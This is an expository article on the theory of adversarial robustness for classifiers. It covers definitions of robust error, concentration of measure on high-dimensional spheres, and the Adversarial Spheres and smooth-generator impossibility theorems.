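# Why zero robust error can be impossible even when labels are deterministic

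## What zero robust error means when every input has one correct label

A classifier is a function that gives every possible input a label, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. In 2013 researchers reported that neural networks with excellent accuracy on ordinary images fail on images altered too slightly for a person to notice. Defences have reduced the problem but not removed it. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) cites 71% accuracy for a leading defence on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, when an attacker may shift each colour value by up to 8/255 of its range. It cites more than 99% for a network that faces no attacker.

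Early guesses were that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are too nonlinear or because training overfits. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued instead that networks behave too much like linear models. If a linear model has n input features and weights of average size m, then moving every feature by ε in the worst direction changes the output by εmn, which grows with n even though no feature moves by more than ε. Other proposals pointed to properties of a network's weight matrices, or to inputs lying away from the region where natural data occur. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) observed that all of these explanations assume "some sort of flaw in model architecture or training procedure".

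Goodfellow and colleagues also argued that deep networks can at least represent a robust function, if one exists, because a network with a single hidden layer and enough units can approximate any function. From 2018 on, researchers proved that for some data, every classifier, trained or not, fails on some inputs after a small perturbation, even though each input has exactly one correct label. This sounds contradictory, because the rule that assigns the correct labels is itself a classifier and never makes a mistake. Whether it is a contradiction depends on how failure is defined.

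### The setting

The data distribution gives the probability of each input or, for continuous inputs, each region of inputs. Its support is the part of the input space where inputs occur (formally, the smallest closed set with probability 1). A distribution has deterministic labels if every input has exactly one correct label. Chowdhury and Urner (2021) express this in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* as the condition that the probability of label 1, given the input, is always 0 or 1. A scrawled digit that half of all readers take for a 1 and half for a 7 would not meet this condition, because its probability of label 1 would be between 0 and 1.

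The true labelling is the function c that gives each input its correct label. A classifier h is any function from inputs to labels, including one that nobody could train. Its ordinary error is Pr[h(x) ≠ c(x)], the probability that it mislabels a random input x. With deterministic labels, the lowest possible ordinary error is 0, because c is itself a classifier. Whether a learning algorithm could find c from a finite number of examples is a separate question.

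A metric is a rule for measuring the distance between two inputs. For images, it is usually the Euclidean distance or the largest change to any one pixel value. For strings of bits, it is the Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two strings differ. The perturbation ball of x, with radius ε, contains every point within distance ε of x. Some definitions exclude points at distance exactly ε, which matters only in borderline cases. The ball can contain points outside the support, such as a photograph with a faint overlaid pattern that no camera would produce.

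### Three definitions of failure

Suppose an attacker replaces x with some x′ from its perturbation ball. The attack succeeds if the classifier's answer h(x′) differs from a reference label, but researchers have chosen different reference labels. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts the literature by this choice.

| Definition | An input x fails if some x′ in its ball has | Alternative name |
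|---|---|---|
| Error region | h(x′) ≠ c(x′) | exact in the ball |
| Prediction change | h(x′) ≠ h(x) | |
| Corrupted instance | h(x′) ≠ c(x) | constant in the ball |

The alternative names come from *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019). h must match c exactly at every point of the ball to pass in the error-region sense, and must give the constant label c(x) throughout the ball to pass in the corrupted-instance sense.

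In the error-region case, the attacker wins by reaching a point that h mislabels, and the error-region robust error is the probability that such a point is within reach. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) uses an equivalent form based on the ε-expansion of the set of inputs that h mislabels, which is that set together with every point within distance ε of it. The error-region robust error is the probability of this larger set, so how often attacks can succeed depends on how fast the mislabeled set grows when expanded.

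The prediction-change definition ignores the correct label. An attacker succeeds by changing h's prediction, and the prediction-change robustness at x is the distance from x to the nearest point where the prediction differs from h(x). A classifier that gives every input the same label never changes its prediction, so it is perfectly robust in this sense, however inaccurate it is.

The corrupted-instance definition fits someone who receives a tampered copy x′ and wants the label of the original behind it. Chowdhury and Urner describe it as the most commonly used notion. "Robust error" without a qualifier means this one:

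robust error of h = Pr[some x′ in the perturbation ball of x has h(x′) ≠ c(x)].

These probabilities exist only if the set of failing inputs is measurable, meaning that the distribution assigns it a probability. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) shows that some published definitions do not guarantee this, and that in Euclidean space it is enough to work with Lebesgue-measurable sets, the standard class of sets that have a volume.

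### When the definitions agree and when they come apart

Diochnos and colleagues give two conditions that together make the definitions coincide. The first, "initial correctness", is that h is right on the original inputs, and the second, "truth proximity", is that the correct label does not change inside a perturbation ball. If both hold, then h(x), c(x) and c(x′) are all the same label, so it doesn't matter which one is the reference. Both conditions hold approximately for accurate image classifiers and very small perturbations, and Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, conclude that in practice the definitions are then nearly equivalent. The impossibility theorems concern cases where near equivalence is not enough.

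Part of the agreement survives without truth proximity. If h is right on x, then "h(x′) differs from c(x)" and "h(x′) differs from h(x)" are the same condition. If h is wrong on x, then x fails at once, with x′ = x. So

robust error = ordinary error + Pr[h is right on x but switches its answer somewhere in the ball].

The robust error is therefore never below the ordinary error, so a classifier with zero robust error must be perfectly accurate. For a perfectly accurate classifier, the robust error is the probability that its answer changes within distance ε of the input.

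Either robust error or error-region robust error can be the larger of the two, as Gourdeau and colleagues point out. In the following example, the error-region robust error is larger. Let the input be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the correct label c be 0 for numbers below 0.9 and 1 from 0.9 up. Let h switch from 0 to 1 at 0.5, and let ε be 0.2. Then h outputs 1 everywhere in the ball around the input 1, which runs from 0.8 to 1.2, and 0 everywhere in the ball around the input 0, so the robust error is 0. But between 0.8 and 0.9 the correct label is 0 and h outputs 1, so the input 1 fails in the error-region sense and the error-region robust error is 1/2. The difference comes entirely from points that never occur as inputs, which is a reason to be careful about how c is defined off the support.

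Even on very ordinary problems, the number of changes needed to switch a classifier's answer can differ widely from the number needed to reach an error. Diochnos and colleagues analyzed monotone conjunctions, which are functions of n bits that output 1 exactly when every bit on some list is 1. They assumed all n-bit strings are equally likely. Suppose the correct function c uses a list of 3 bits and h uses a list of 50 that includes those 3. By their formula, an attacker has to flip about 25 bits on average to make h switch its answer. Reaching an input that h gets wrong takes at most 4 flips. The attacker sets the 3 correct bits to 1, which makes the correct answer 1, and h still answers 0 unless the other 47 bits on its list are all 1. In that case, flipping any one of those 47 produces an error. So h looks very robust by the first measure but fragile by the second. If h equals c, the comparison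 reverses. An attacker can still switch the answer by flipping about half of the listed bits, but no number of flips leads to an error because h makes none.

### What "no classifier attains zero" is a claim about

When h = c, the error-region condition becomes c(x′) ≠ c(x′), which never holds, so the true labelling has zero error-region robust error for every distribution, metric and radius. The corrupted-instance condition becomes c(x′) ≠ c(x), which some x′ satisfies whenever the ball around x contains a point from another class, so a classifier that labels every input correctly can still have positive robust error under this definition.

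Gourdeau and colleagues give parity functions as an extreme case. A parity function outputs whether the number of 1s among certain chosen bits is odd or even. Flipping any one of those bits reverses the correct label, so at a radius of one bit, every input counts as an error and the true labelling has robust error 1.

Chowdhury and Urner give an even smaller example, with two equally likely inputs that have different labels and lie less than ε apart. Again the true labelling has robust error 1. A classifier that always predicts 0 has robust error 1/2. No classifier can do better, because the ε-balls around both inputs contain the first input, and any label given to that point is wrong for one of the two inputs. The most accurate classifier and the most robust one disagree on half of the data.

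The claim that no classifier attains zero robust error can therefore hold only under the corrupted-instance definition. It is false under the error-region definition whenever labels are deterministic, because c attains zero, and under the prediction-change definition, because a constant classifier does. Pydi and Jog likewise note that zero robust error under the corrupted-instance definition requires the supports of the classes to be at least 2ε apart, and that the other two definitions have no such requirement.

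Impossibility theorems in error-region terms therefore need an extra premise, that the classifier already makes some errors. The main theorem of Mahloujifar and colleagues applies once the ordinary error exceeds a threshold that depends on the distribution and the radius. Gilmer and colleagues bound the average distance to the nearest error by a quantity that depends on how common errors are. These results show how an attacker can turn a small ordinary error into a large one, so they do not apply to a perfectly accurate classifier. Both kinds of theorem are summarized as showing that adversarial examples are inevitable, so it is worth checking which definition a theorem uses.

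Researchers disagree about which definition should count as robustness. Diochnos and colleagues favour the error region because it guarantees that the altered input is misclassified. If the correct label changes between x and x′, a classifier that changes its answer too may be right, but this counts as a failure under the corrupted-instance definition. Gourdeau and colleagues also favour the error region, and add that under the corrupted-instance definition, only constant functions can have zero robust error when the space is bounded and the radius is large enough.

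The corrupted-instance definition is practical because anyone can evaluate it from h and the known label of x. The error-region definition requires the correct label of every point in the ball, which nobody has for images. The corrupted-instance definition also fits the usual reason for wanting robustness, which is that small perturbations ought not to matter. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that an 8-bit image discards everything below 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not respond to changes smaller than that. They limit this argument to problems "with well-separated classes". Where classes come close together, a classifier that gives one label throughout every ball must be wrong somewhere. Chowdhury and Urner (2022), in *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy*, conclude that the radius should vary from place to place with the process that generates the data.

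That seems a fair objection to treating any positive robust error as a defect of the classifier. It is still worth asking whether zero robust error is attainable, because people who build defences fix a radius in advance and measure robust error at that radius. It matters a good deal to them whether the lowest attainable error is 0% or 30%.

### An example on an interval

Suppose inputs are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, the correct label is 1 above one half and 0 otherwise, and ε is at most 1/4. The true labelling has ordinary error 0 and error-region robust error 0. It fails in the corrupted-instance sense on inputs within ε of one half, because a shift of at most ε can carry them across the boundary. These inputs form a band of width 2ε, so the corrupted-instance robust error is 2ε, or 2% of all inputs when ε = 0.01.

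No classifier has robust error below 2ε. The proof pairs inputs on one side of the boundary with inputs on the other. A comparison with two other classifiers shows that some classifiers achieve 2ε.

| Classifier | Ordinary error | Error-region robust error | Probability that the answer switches within ε | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labelling | 0 | 0 | 2ε | 2ε |
| Threshold at 1/2 + s, with s above 0 and at most ε | s | s + 2ε | 2ε | 2ε |
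| Always answers 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 + ε | 0 | 1/2 |

Moving the threshold slightly to the right makes the classifier robustly correct on some more inputs with label 0 but no longer robustly correct on equally many with label 1, so the robust error doesn't change. This agrees with a general condition in Frank's paper. In one dimension, if an optimal classifier switches from 0 to 1 at a point a, then the density of label-1 inputs at a + ε must equal the density of label-0 inputs at a − ε (provided the densities are continuous there). Here both densities equal 1 for every a within ε of one half, so every such threshold meets the condition.

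In the error-region column, by contrast, the value jumps from 0 at the perfect threshold to slightly more than 2ε at a threshold that is off by one part in a million. If there is any error at the boundary, every input within ε of it fails. This is how the premise of "some errors, however few" can lead to such strong conclusions in the error-region theorems.

On the interval, the true labelling is among the best classifiers for robust error, but this isn't always the case. In one of Frank's examples, inputs within 1/4 of zero have label −1 and make up 10% of the data, while inputs at distances from 1/4 to 1 on either side have label +1 and make up the other 90%. Take ε = 1/8. The true labelling fails on half of the −1 inputs (5% of the data) and on the +1 inputs within 1/8 of a boundary (15% of the data), so its robust error is 20%. A classifier that answers +1 everywhere gets every −1 input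 wrong but has a robust error of only 10%, which Frank proves is the minimum at this radius.

The interval example is one-dimensional and every label is certain, so robust error can be unavoidable even without high dimension or label noise. Only inputs near the boundary are at risk, and the unavoidable error is proportional to ε, so it is small when the radius is small. Images have thousands of dimensions, and for them the open question was why the unavoidable error should become large at a radius that still looks tiny.

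## January 2018: small error rates on concentric spheres

On the interval, only a fraction 2ε of the inputs lay within ε of the boundary. In high dimensions, an equally narrow band can contain almost all of the data. If the boundary is an equator of a sphere of radius 1, the points within 0.1 of it make up 10% of the sphere in three dimensions and about 97% in 500 dimensions.

### Why most of the sphere lies near any equator

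The coordinates of a point on the unit sphere in n dimensions satisfy x₁² + … + xₙ² = 1. By symmetry, each square averages 1/n, so a typical coordinate has size about 1/√n, which is 0.045 for n = 500. A typical point therefore lies only about 0.045 from the equator x₁ = 0. The same is true of every other equator, because rotating the sphere leaves it unchanged.

The slice of the sphere at height x₁ = t is a smaller sphere with radius √(1 − t²), and its size is proportional to a high power of that radius. Correcting for the slope of the surface gives the exact density of x₁ at t, which is proportional to (1 − t²)^((n−3)/2). For n = 3 the exponent is 0 and all heights are equally likely, which Klartag (2026) traces back to Archimedes in *Isoperimetry and Convex Geometry in High Dimensions*. For n = 500 the exponent is 248.5, so the density at height 0.1 is about 8% of the density at the equator,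 and at height 0.2 it is about 0.004%. For large n, x₁ is very close to a normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1/n.

This describes what happens near a flat cut, but a classifier's mistakes can form a set of any shape. An isoperimetric inequality gives a lower bound on the size of a set's ε-expansion from the set's size alone, whatever its shape. Among all sets that cover a given fraction of the sphere, a cap, which is the part of the sphere on one side of a flat cut, has the smallest ε-expansion for every ε.

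A hemisphere is a cap that covers half of the sphere, so every set that covers half expands at least as fast as a hemisphere does. Aubrun, Jenkinson and Szarek (2024), in *Optimal constants in concentration inequalities on the sphere*, proved a convenient form of the resulting bound. If n is above 2 and a set covers at least half of the sphere, its t-expansion covers at least

1 − ½·exp(−nt²/2).

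For n = 500, that is 95.9% at t = 0.1 and 99.998% at t = 0.2. In three dimensions, expanding a hemisphere by 0.1 brings it only to 55%. In high dimensions, slightly expanding any set that holds half the probability is enough to capture nearly all of it, a property mathematicians call concentration of measure.

Klartag, following Gromov and Milman, gives a short argument for why this happens, though with weaker constants. Let A cover at least half of the sphere, and let B be the set of points at least ε away from A. Thickening both sets slightly inward gives them volume inside the unit ball. Any point in the thickened A is at least about ε from any point in the thickened B, so their midpoint is at most about 1 − kε² from the centre, for some constant k. The midpoints therefore fit in a smaller ball, whose volume is (1 − kε²)ⁿ times that of the unit ball. By the Brunn–Minkowski inequality,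 the volume of the set of midpoints is at least the geometric mean of the volumes of the two thickened sets. Since A is large, B must be exponentially small in nε².

### The data and the theorem

In *Adversarial Spheres*, which first appeared in January 2018, Gilmer and colleagues used this geometry to study classifiers. Their data lie on two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and one of radius 1.3, a value they describe as arbitrary. Each input is a uniformly random point on one of the two spheres, chosen with equal probability. The correct label is 0 on the inner sphere and 1 on the outer one, so labels are deterministic and depend only on the input's norm, its distance from the origin. The researchers wanted data with a known distribution, a boundary that a network could learn exactly, and a dimension they could vary.

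For a given classifier, let E be the set of points on the inner sphere that it mislabels, and let μ be the fraction of the inner sphere that E covers. Let d(E) be the average distance from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest point of E. The theorem is that, for every classifier with μ between 0 and 1/2, d(E) is at most of order

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n.

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable, so Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the value that the variable exceeds with probability μ. The bound has no term for the classifier's architecture or training.

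The proof starts by finding the worst shape for E. The average of a non-negative quantity is the integral of the probability that it exceeds t, so

d(E) = ∫₀^∞ (1 − fraction covered by the t-expansion of E) dt.

Among sets of the same size, a cap has the smallest t-expansion for every t, so no other set has a larger average distance. Calculating d(E) for a cap is therefore enough.

The cap consists of the points with x₁ above some height h. Since x₁ is approximately normal with standard deviation 1/√n, the cap covers a fraction μ of the sphere when h = Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n. A point at a height x₁ below h is about h − x₁ from the cap, because curvature matters little at such small heights. The average of x₁ is 0, so the average distance is about h, which is the bound.

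This last step assigns a negative distance to points inside the cap, when their distance is 0. With α = Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) and φ the normal density, the corrected average is (αΦ(α) + φ(α))/√n. For μ = 0.01 and n = 500, the correction changes 0.1040 to 0.1042. It matters only when μ is close to 1/2. At μ = 1/2, the simple formula gives 0, but the average distance to a hemisphere is about 0.4/√n.

| Error rate μ on the inner sphere | Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) | Largest average distance, n = 500 | Largest average distance, n = 50,000 |
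|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.33 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 3.72 | 0.17 | 0.017 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 5.20 | 0.23 | 0.023 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 9.26 | 0.41 | 0.041 |

For comparison, two random points on the unit sphere lie about √2 ≈ 1.41 apart, as *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) notes. The squared distance between them is 2 − 2x·y, and the inner product x·y is close to zero for the same reason that x₁ is. When Gilmer and colleagues sampled 10,000 points on the inner sphere in 500 dimensions, even the closest pair was 1.25 apart. So if a classifier is wrong on one point in a hundred, the average point is within about 0.10 of an error, while the nearest other point in a large sample is more than ten times as far away.

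The table also shows that the distance grows slowly as the error rate falls. In 500 dimensions, the error rate has to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000 to double the distance from 0.10 to 0.21. Raising the dimension a hundredfold at a fixed error rate divides the distance by ten.

The same calculation gives a lower bound on how often an attacker succeeds. In 500 dimensions, a cap that covers 1% of the sphere grows to cover about 46% when expanded by 0.1, and about 98% when expanded by 0.2. Any other set of that size grows at least as much. So if a classifier has a 1% error rate on the inner sphere, an attacker who can move points by up to 0.1 succeeds on at least about 46% of that sphere, and one who can move them by up to 0.2 succeeds on at least about 98%.

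The inequality also applies to the set of correctly labelled points, so mislabelled points cannot lie deep inside the error set. At an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions, a mislabelled point is on average at most about 0.015 from a correctly labelled one. Most ordinary errors are therefore "adversarial" relative to some nearby input, and Gilmer and colleagues saw no hope of detecting attacks by finding a feature that marks adversarial examples as a special class.

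### What trained networks did

The researchers first trained a ReLU network, a standard type whose units output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. It had two hidden layers of 1,000 units, and they trained it on 50 million different points in 500 dimensions. It made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere. That result alone makes an error rate above 3 in 10 million very unlikely.

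They then searched for errors with an attack that never leaves the sphere. Starting from a random data point, the attack repeatedly takes a small step that increases the network's loss and rescales the result to its original norm, stopping at the first error. It found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from starting points on the inner sphere. This is compatible with the theorem, which allows an average distance of up to 0.23 at an error rate of 10⁻⁷. The attack may miss the nearest error, so the true average could be smaller.

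Keeping the norm fixed also keeps the correct label fixed, so these failures count under both the error-region and corrupted-instance definitions. They also show that adversarial examples can arise on the data surface, not only away from it. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) argued that a large codimension, the number of dimensions by which the surrounding space exceeds the data, gives an attacker many directions in which to leave the data. A sphere has codimension 1, the smallest possible for such a surface, and the attacker here found errors without leaving it.

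On a two-dimensional slice through the input space in random directions, the network's decision boundary was close to the ideal circle halfway between the two spheres. On a slice through two errors found by the attack, the network mislabelled the entire circle where the slice met the outer sphere. Such slices are so rare that 20 million random points had turned up no errors.

The attack's success depended strongly on dimension. In two dimensions, 100 training points were enough for a network with the same architecture to make no errors on the data. In dimensions from 10 to 90, the attack eventually stopped finding errors, although a failed attack does not prove that none exist. The average distance levelled off at about 0.7 in 100 dimensions and about 0.18 in 500 dimensions.

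To test whether the architecture was at fault, Gilmer and colleagues also built a network suited to the task. This "quadratic network" squares the outputs of its hidden units and adds them up. After a suitable rotation of the input from x to z, it assigns a point to the inner sphere when

α₁z₁² + … + αₙzₙ² < 1,

where the coefficients αᵢ depend on the trained weights. The boundary is an ellipsoid. A point of the inner sphere lying on axis i gives the sum αᵢ, and a point of the outer sphere on that axis gives 1.69αᵢ. The network is therefore perfect exactly when every coefficient is between 1/1.69 ≈ 0.59 and 1, so nobody has to search for errors to know whether they exist.

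Trained on 50 million fresh points, the quadratic network became perfect, with all 500 coefficients in the allowed range. Trained repeatedly on a fixed set of one million points, it again made no errors on 20 million test points, but 325 of its 500 coefficients were outside the range. The researchers estimated its error rate at about 10⁻²⁰. (A figure caption in the same paper gives 394 wrong coefficients and an error rate of 10⁻¹¹, perhaps from a different run.)

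A network can have that many wrong coefficients and still misclassify almost no inputs because the errors in the coefficients average out. Suppose 250 coefficients were 0.3 and the other 250 were 1.3, so that all 500 were wrong. At a typical point on the inner sphere, each zᵢ² is about 1/500, so the sum is close to the average coefficient, 0.8, and the network classifies the point correctly. On the outer sphere the sum is about 1.35, which also gives the correct answer. The normal approximation that Gilmer and colleagues used gives this network fewer than 3 errors per billion inputs.

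Errors are still close to a typical inner point. About half of such a point's squared length lies along the axes with coefficient 1.3. An attacker can raise that share to 70% by moving the point about 0.21 along the sphere, which brings the sum to 1 and changes the network's answer. A random point almost never has such an uneven split, because hundreds of small deviations would have to go in the same direction by chance, while an attacker can choose them all together.

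Training can move a network away from a perfect solution. The researchers started one quadratic network at such a solution, with every coefficient in the allowed range, and then trained it. Its average loss on test data fell, but its worst-case loss rose quickly, and after 1,000 steps it had adversarial examples. Greater confidence on typical points lowers the loss, and moving coefficients outside the allowed range can increase that confidence.

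The network size needed for a tiny error rate can be much smaller than the size needed for zero error. In 2,000 dimensions, the output of a quadratic network with 1,000 hidden units cannot depend on at least 1,000 directions, so it misclassifies points on the outer sphere along those directions. Gilmer and colleagues nevertheless estimated its error rate at 10⁻²¹ on the inner sphere and 10⁻⁹ on the outer one.

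For the most direct comparison with the theorem, they trained 60 networks in 500 dimensions. They used three architectures (the two above and an eight-layer ReLU network with 29 million parameters), five amounts of training data (from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply) and four random starts for each combination. At several stages of training, they estimated the error rate from a million random points and the average distance to an error from 100 attacks. For all three architectures, the average distance was close to the theoretical maximum for the measured error rate.

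This result is stronger than the theorem requires. The theorem sets a maximum distance for any classifier, but it doesn't imply that trained networks will come near it, and errors scattered over the sphere would be much closer to typical points. The comparison excludes the most accurate networks, because a million samples were too few to measure their error rates. The attack also tends to overestimate distances, and a few networks appeared to slightly exceed the theoretical maximum. The true distances may be somewhat further below the curve than the measured ones, but the measurements give no sign that any of these architectures has errors unusually close to typical points.

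### A perfect classifier on the same data

Zero robust error is still possible on these spheres. A classifier that outputs 0 when the norm is below 1.15 and 1 otherwise makes no mistakes on either sphere. A perturbation shorter than 0.15 cannot take an inner point up to norm 1.15 or an outer point below it, so the classifier's robust error is 0 at every perturbation radius below 0.15, in any number of dimensions.

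The lowest attainable robust error jumps from 0 to 1/2 at radius 0.15, where the perturbation balls of the two spheres first touch. Each inner point x can be paired with the outer point 1.3x. The point 1.15x is at distance 0.15 from both, and a classifier can give it only one label, so at least one input in every pair fails. Every classifier therefore has robust error of at least 1/2, and a constant classifier achieves exactly 1/2.

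The theorem applies only to classifiers that already make errors. At radius 0.1 in 500 dimensions, a classifier that mislabels 1% of the inner sphere has robust error of at least 46% there, while a rule that classifies points by their norm has none. High dimension turns a small error rate into a large robust error, but it doesn't force a classifier to make errors in the first place. An attacker who keeps the norm fixed, as in the experiments, cannot make the norm rule misclassify a point at any distance, so the measured distance of 0.18 is not a limit on what a classifier can achieve.

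Gilmer and colleagues wrote that they did not aim to present a dataset that is hard to solve, and they observed that enough data and a suitable model can remove adversarial examples from it. They contrasted their result with an impossibility theorem, published a month later, that covers even perfect classifiers. Accuracy and robustness improve together here, although the abstract of *Adversarial Spheres* refers to a "fundamental tradeoff" between test error and distance to the nearest error, which could suggest that robustness reduces accuracy.

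Later work on the same data confirms that the obstacle is finding a good classifier. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) notes that the two spheres are perfectly separable. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* describes a method that, with modest training data, makes almost no errors on them, with or without an attacker. The method uses distances between samples, which are about 1.41 for two points on the inner sphere and 1.84 for two points on the outer sphere.

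Some accounts nevertheless describe the spheres paper as an impossibility result. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) describes it as "arguing the inevitability of adversarial examples". Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues write that, on concentric spheres, "adversarial examples exist even for an optimal classifier". If "optimal" means perfectly accurate, the norm rule is a counterexample at every perturbation radius below 0.15. The statement would be true of a classifier whose errors form a cap, but that classifier is optimal only among those with the same positive error rate. Zhao (2026) is more careful, writing in *From Approximation to Emergence* that high-dimensional geometry "can make small error sets close to many points".

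For data like these, the theorem means that explaining why accurate classifiers are vulnerable comes down to explaining why they still make a few errors. How far this result applies to other distributions depends on how quickly sets expand under them. Mahloujifar and colleagues extended the argument to general concentrated spaces later in 2018. But for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues could already construct a 1% error set that lies far from most images.

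## February 2018: data from a smooth generator

The concentric spheres have a gap between them, so a perfect classifier with zero robust error is possible. A month after the spheres result appeared, *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) proved a bound that applies to perfect classifiers too. The proof assumes that a smooth function turns random numbers into images.

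The generator g maps a latent vector z, a list of d independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1, to an image g(z). Generative adversarial networks (GANs) and variational autoencoders, two popular kinds of image generator at the time, work this way, with a trained neural network as g.

"Smooth" means that a short step in latent space cannot change the image much. A modulus of continuity for g is an increasing function ω such that

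‖g(z) − g(z′)‖ ≤ ω(‖z − z′‖) for all z and z′.

The simplest case is a Lipschitz generator, for which ω(t) = Lt for some constant L. A latent step of length 0.1 then moves the image by at most 0.1L.

### The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality

A classifier that labels images also divides up the latent space, because each z produces an image and each image gets a label. The proof therefore needs a lower bound on how fast sets expand under the normal distribution. Sudakov and Tsirelson proved one in the 1970s, as did Borell independently, starting from the isoperimetric inequality on the sphere. Let Φ again be the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. If a set A has probability Φ(a), then its t-expansion has probability at least

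Φ(a + t).

Half-spaces, the regions on one side of a flat boundary, attain equality. A half-space of probability Φ(a) consists of the points whose coordinate in some direction is below a, and expanding it by t moves the boundary to a + t. By the inequality, no set of the same probability grows more slowly. For example, any set with probability one half has probability at least Φ(2) ≈ 97.7% after an expansion of 2. The inequality does not depend on the dimension d.

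### The theorem and its proof

Take any classifier h, and consider the latent vectors whose images it labels i. Let A be the set of all other latent vectors, and write its probability as Φ(aᵢ). A latent vector with label i is within t of a different label exactly when it lies in the t-expansion of A but not in A itself. By the inequality, such vectors have probability at least Φ(aᵢ + t) − Φ(aᵢ). Vectors with different labels are different vectors, so these probabilities add up:

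Pr[h's answer changes within latent distance t] ≥ Σᵢ (Φ(aᵢ + t) − Φ(aᵢ)).

A latent step of length t moves the image by at most ω(t), so the same lower bound holds for the probability that h's output changes within image distance ε = ω(t). If the generator is Lipschitz with constant L, then t = ε/L.

If h gives each of two labels to half of the images, both aᵢ are 0 and the bound is 2Φ(t) − 1. Fawzi and colleagues also give a simpler bound for any number of labels, provided that none covers more than half of the images:

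1 − √(π/2)·exp(−t²/2).

| Perturbation of the image | Simplified bound | Exact bound, two equal classes | Exact bound, ten equal classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| L/2 | none (negative) | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| L | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| 2L | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.995 |
| 3L | 0.986 | 0.997 | 0.9999 |

More classes make the bound stronger, because each class occupies a smaller region and its members are closer to other classes. Half of all latent vectors lie within 0.67 of a vector with a different label when there are two equal classes, and within 0.36 when there are ten.

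### Perfect, constant and merely accurate classifiers

The theorem uses prediction-change robustness, which does not depend on the correct labels, so it applies even to the true labelling c, which is a perfect classifier. If two classes are equally likely, at least 95% of images have an image of the other class within distance 2L. The robust error of c is therefore at least 95% at that radius, although c has no failures in the error-region sense.

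The bound is 0 for a constant classifier. The set of vectors with some other label is empty and stays empty however far it is expanded, so every term of the sum is 0. The simplified bound doesn't apply, because one label covers more than half of the images. A bound on robust error that holds for every classifier must also take accuracy into account.

Robust error is at least as large as the ordinary error, and at least as large as the probability that h's answer changes inside the ball, because two different answers there cannot both equal c(x). Suppose the two true classes are equally likely and h gives its more common label to a fraction p of the images. Then h's ordinary error is at least p − 50%, and the theorem gives a lower bound on the probability that its answer changes. At radius 2L, as p rises from 50% to 100%, the first bound rises from 0 to 50% and the second falls from 95% to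 0. They cross at about 48%, so every classifier has robust error of at least 48% at this radius, and a constant classifier, with 50%, is close to the best possible. If a classifier's ordinary error is at most 5%, its p is at most 55%, so its robust error is at least 95%.

### Whether 2L is a small perturbation

Fawzi and colleagues compare the perturbation with the typical norm of an image. A latent vector has norm close to √d. If g is the identity function, then L = 1 and images have the same norm as latent vectors. The bound on the perturbation stays fixed as d grows, so a perturbation of 2 is about a fifth of the norm of a typical image when d = 100 and about a fiftieth when d = 10,000.

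For other generators, this comparison needs more than the Lipschitz condition, which limits how far apart images can be but not how close. Suppose that g multiplies one latent coordinate by L and shrinks all the others almost to nothing. The typical image then has a norm of about 0.8L, so a perturbation of 2L is larger than the image. Fawzi and colleagues exclude generators with latent coordinates that have no effect, since adding such coordinates would increase d without changing any image. But the argument needs many coordinates that affect the image about as strongly as the strongest. One NeurIPS (2018) reviewer of the paper questioned this step, writing that the dependence on d was "unclear or possibly incorrect".

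### When the bound is exact

Suppose g(z) = Lz and the correct label depends only on whether the first latent coordinate is positive. A perturbation of size ε can change the label exactly when that coordinate is within ε/L of zero. This happens with probability 2Φ(ε/L) − 1, which equals the bound for every ε, so the same assumptions cannot give a stronger bound for two equally likely classes.

This is the interval example again, with a normal variable instead of a uniform one. About 95% of normal values lie within two standard deviations of the mean, whatever the dimension d. When d is large, the coordinate that decides the label contributes only a small part of the vector's norm, so a change large enough to reverse the label is small relative to the whole vector.

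With three or more classes, the bound is no longer exact, because three half-spaces cannot divide a space without overlapping. Finding the best division into several equal parts is harder. *Unveiling the Latent Space Geometry of Push-Forward Generative Models* (2022) connects this problem with the Gaussian multi-bubble conjecture, which concerns the partition of Gaussian space with the least boundary.

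Other divisions of the latent space can leave far more latent vectors close to the other class than a flat cut does. In an example by Fawzi and colleagues, two classes alternate between unit cubes like the squares of a checkerboard. A latent vector is within t of the other class whenever any of its coordinates is within t of a whole number, which has probability at least 1 − (1 − t)^d for t up to 1/2. With d = 100 and t = 0.05, at least 99.4% of latent vectors are that close to the other class, compared with 4% for a flat cut. Fawzi and colleagues concluded that a robust classifier's boundaries should be flat in latent space, although they may be very curved in image space.

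### Attacks that leave the data, and attacks that transfer

The proof uses a nearby latent vector with a different label, so the altered image is also an output of g. Fawzi and colleagues call the distance to the nearest such image the in-distribution robustness. The unconstrained robustness is the distance to the nearest image of any kind with a different label, including images that g never produces. It cannot be larger than the in-distribution robustness, so the same upper limits apply to it.

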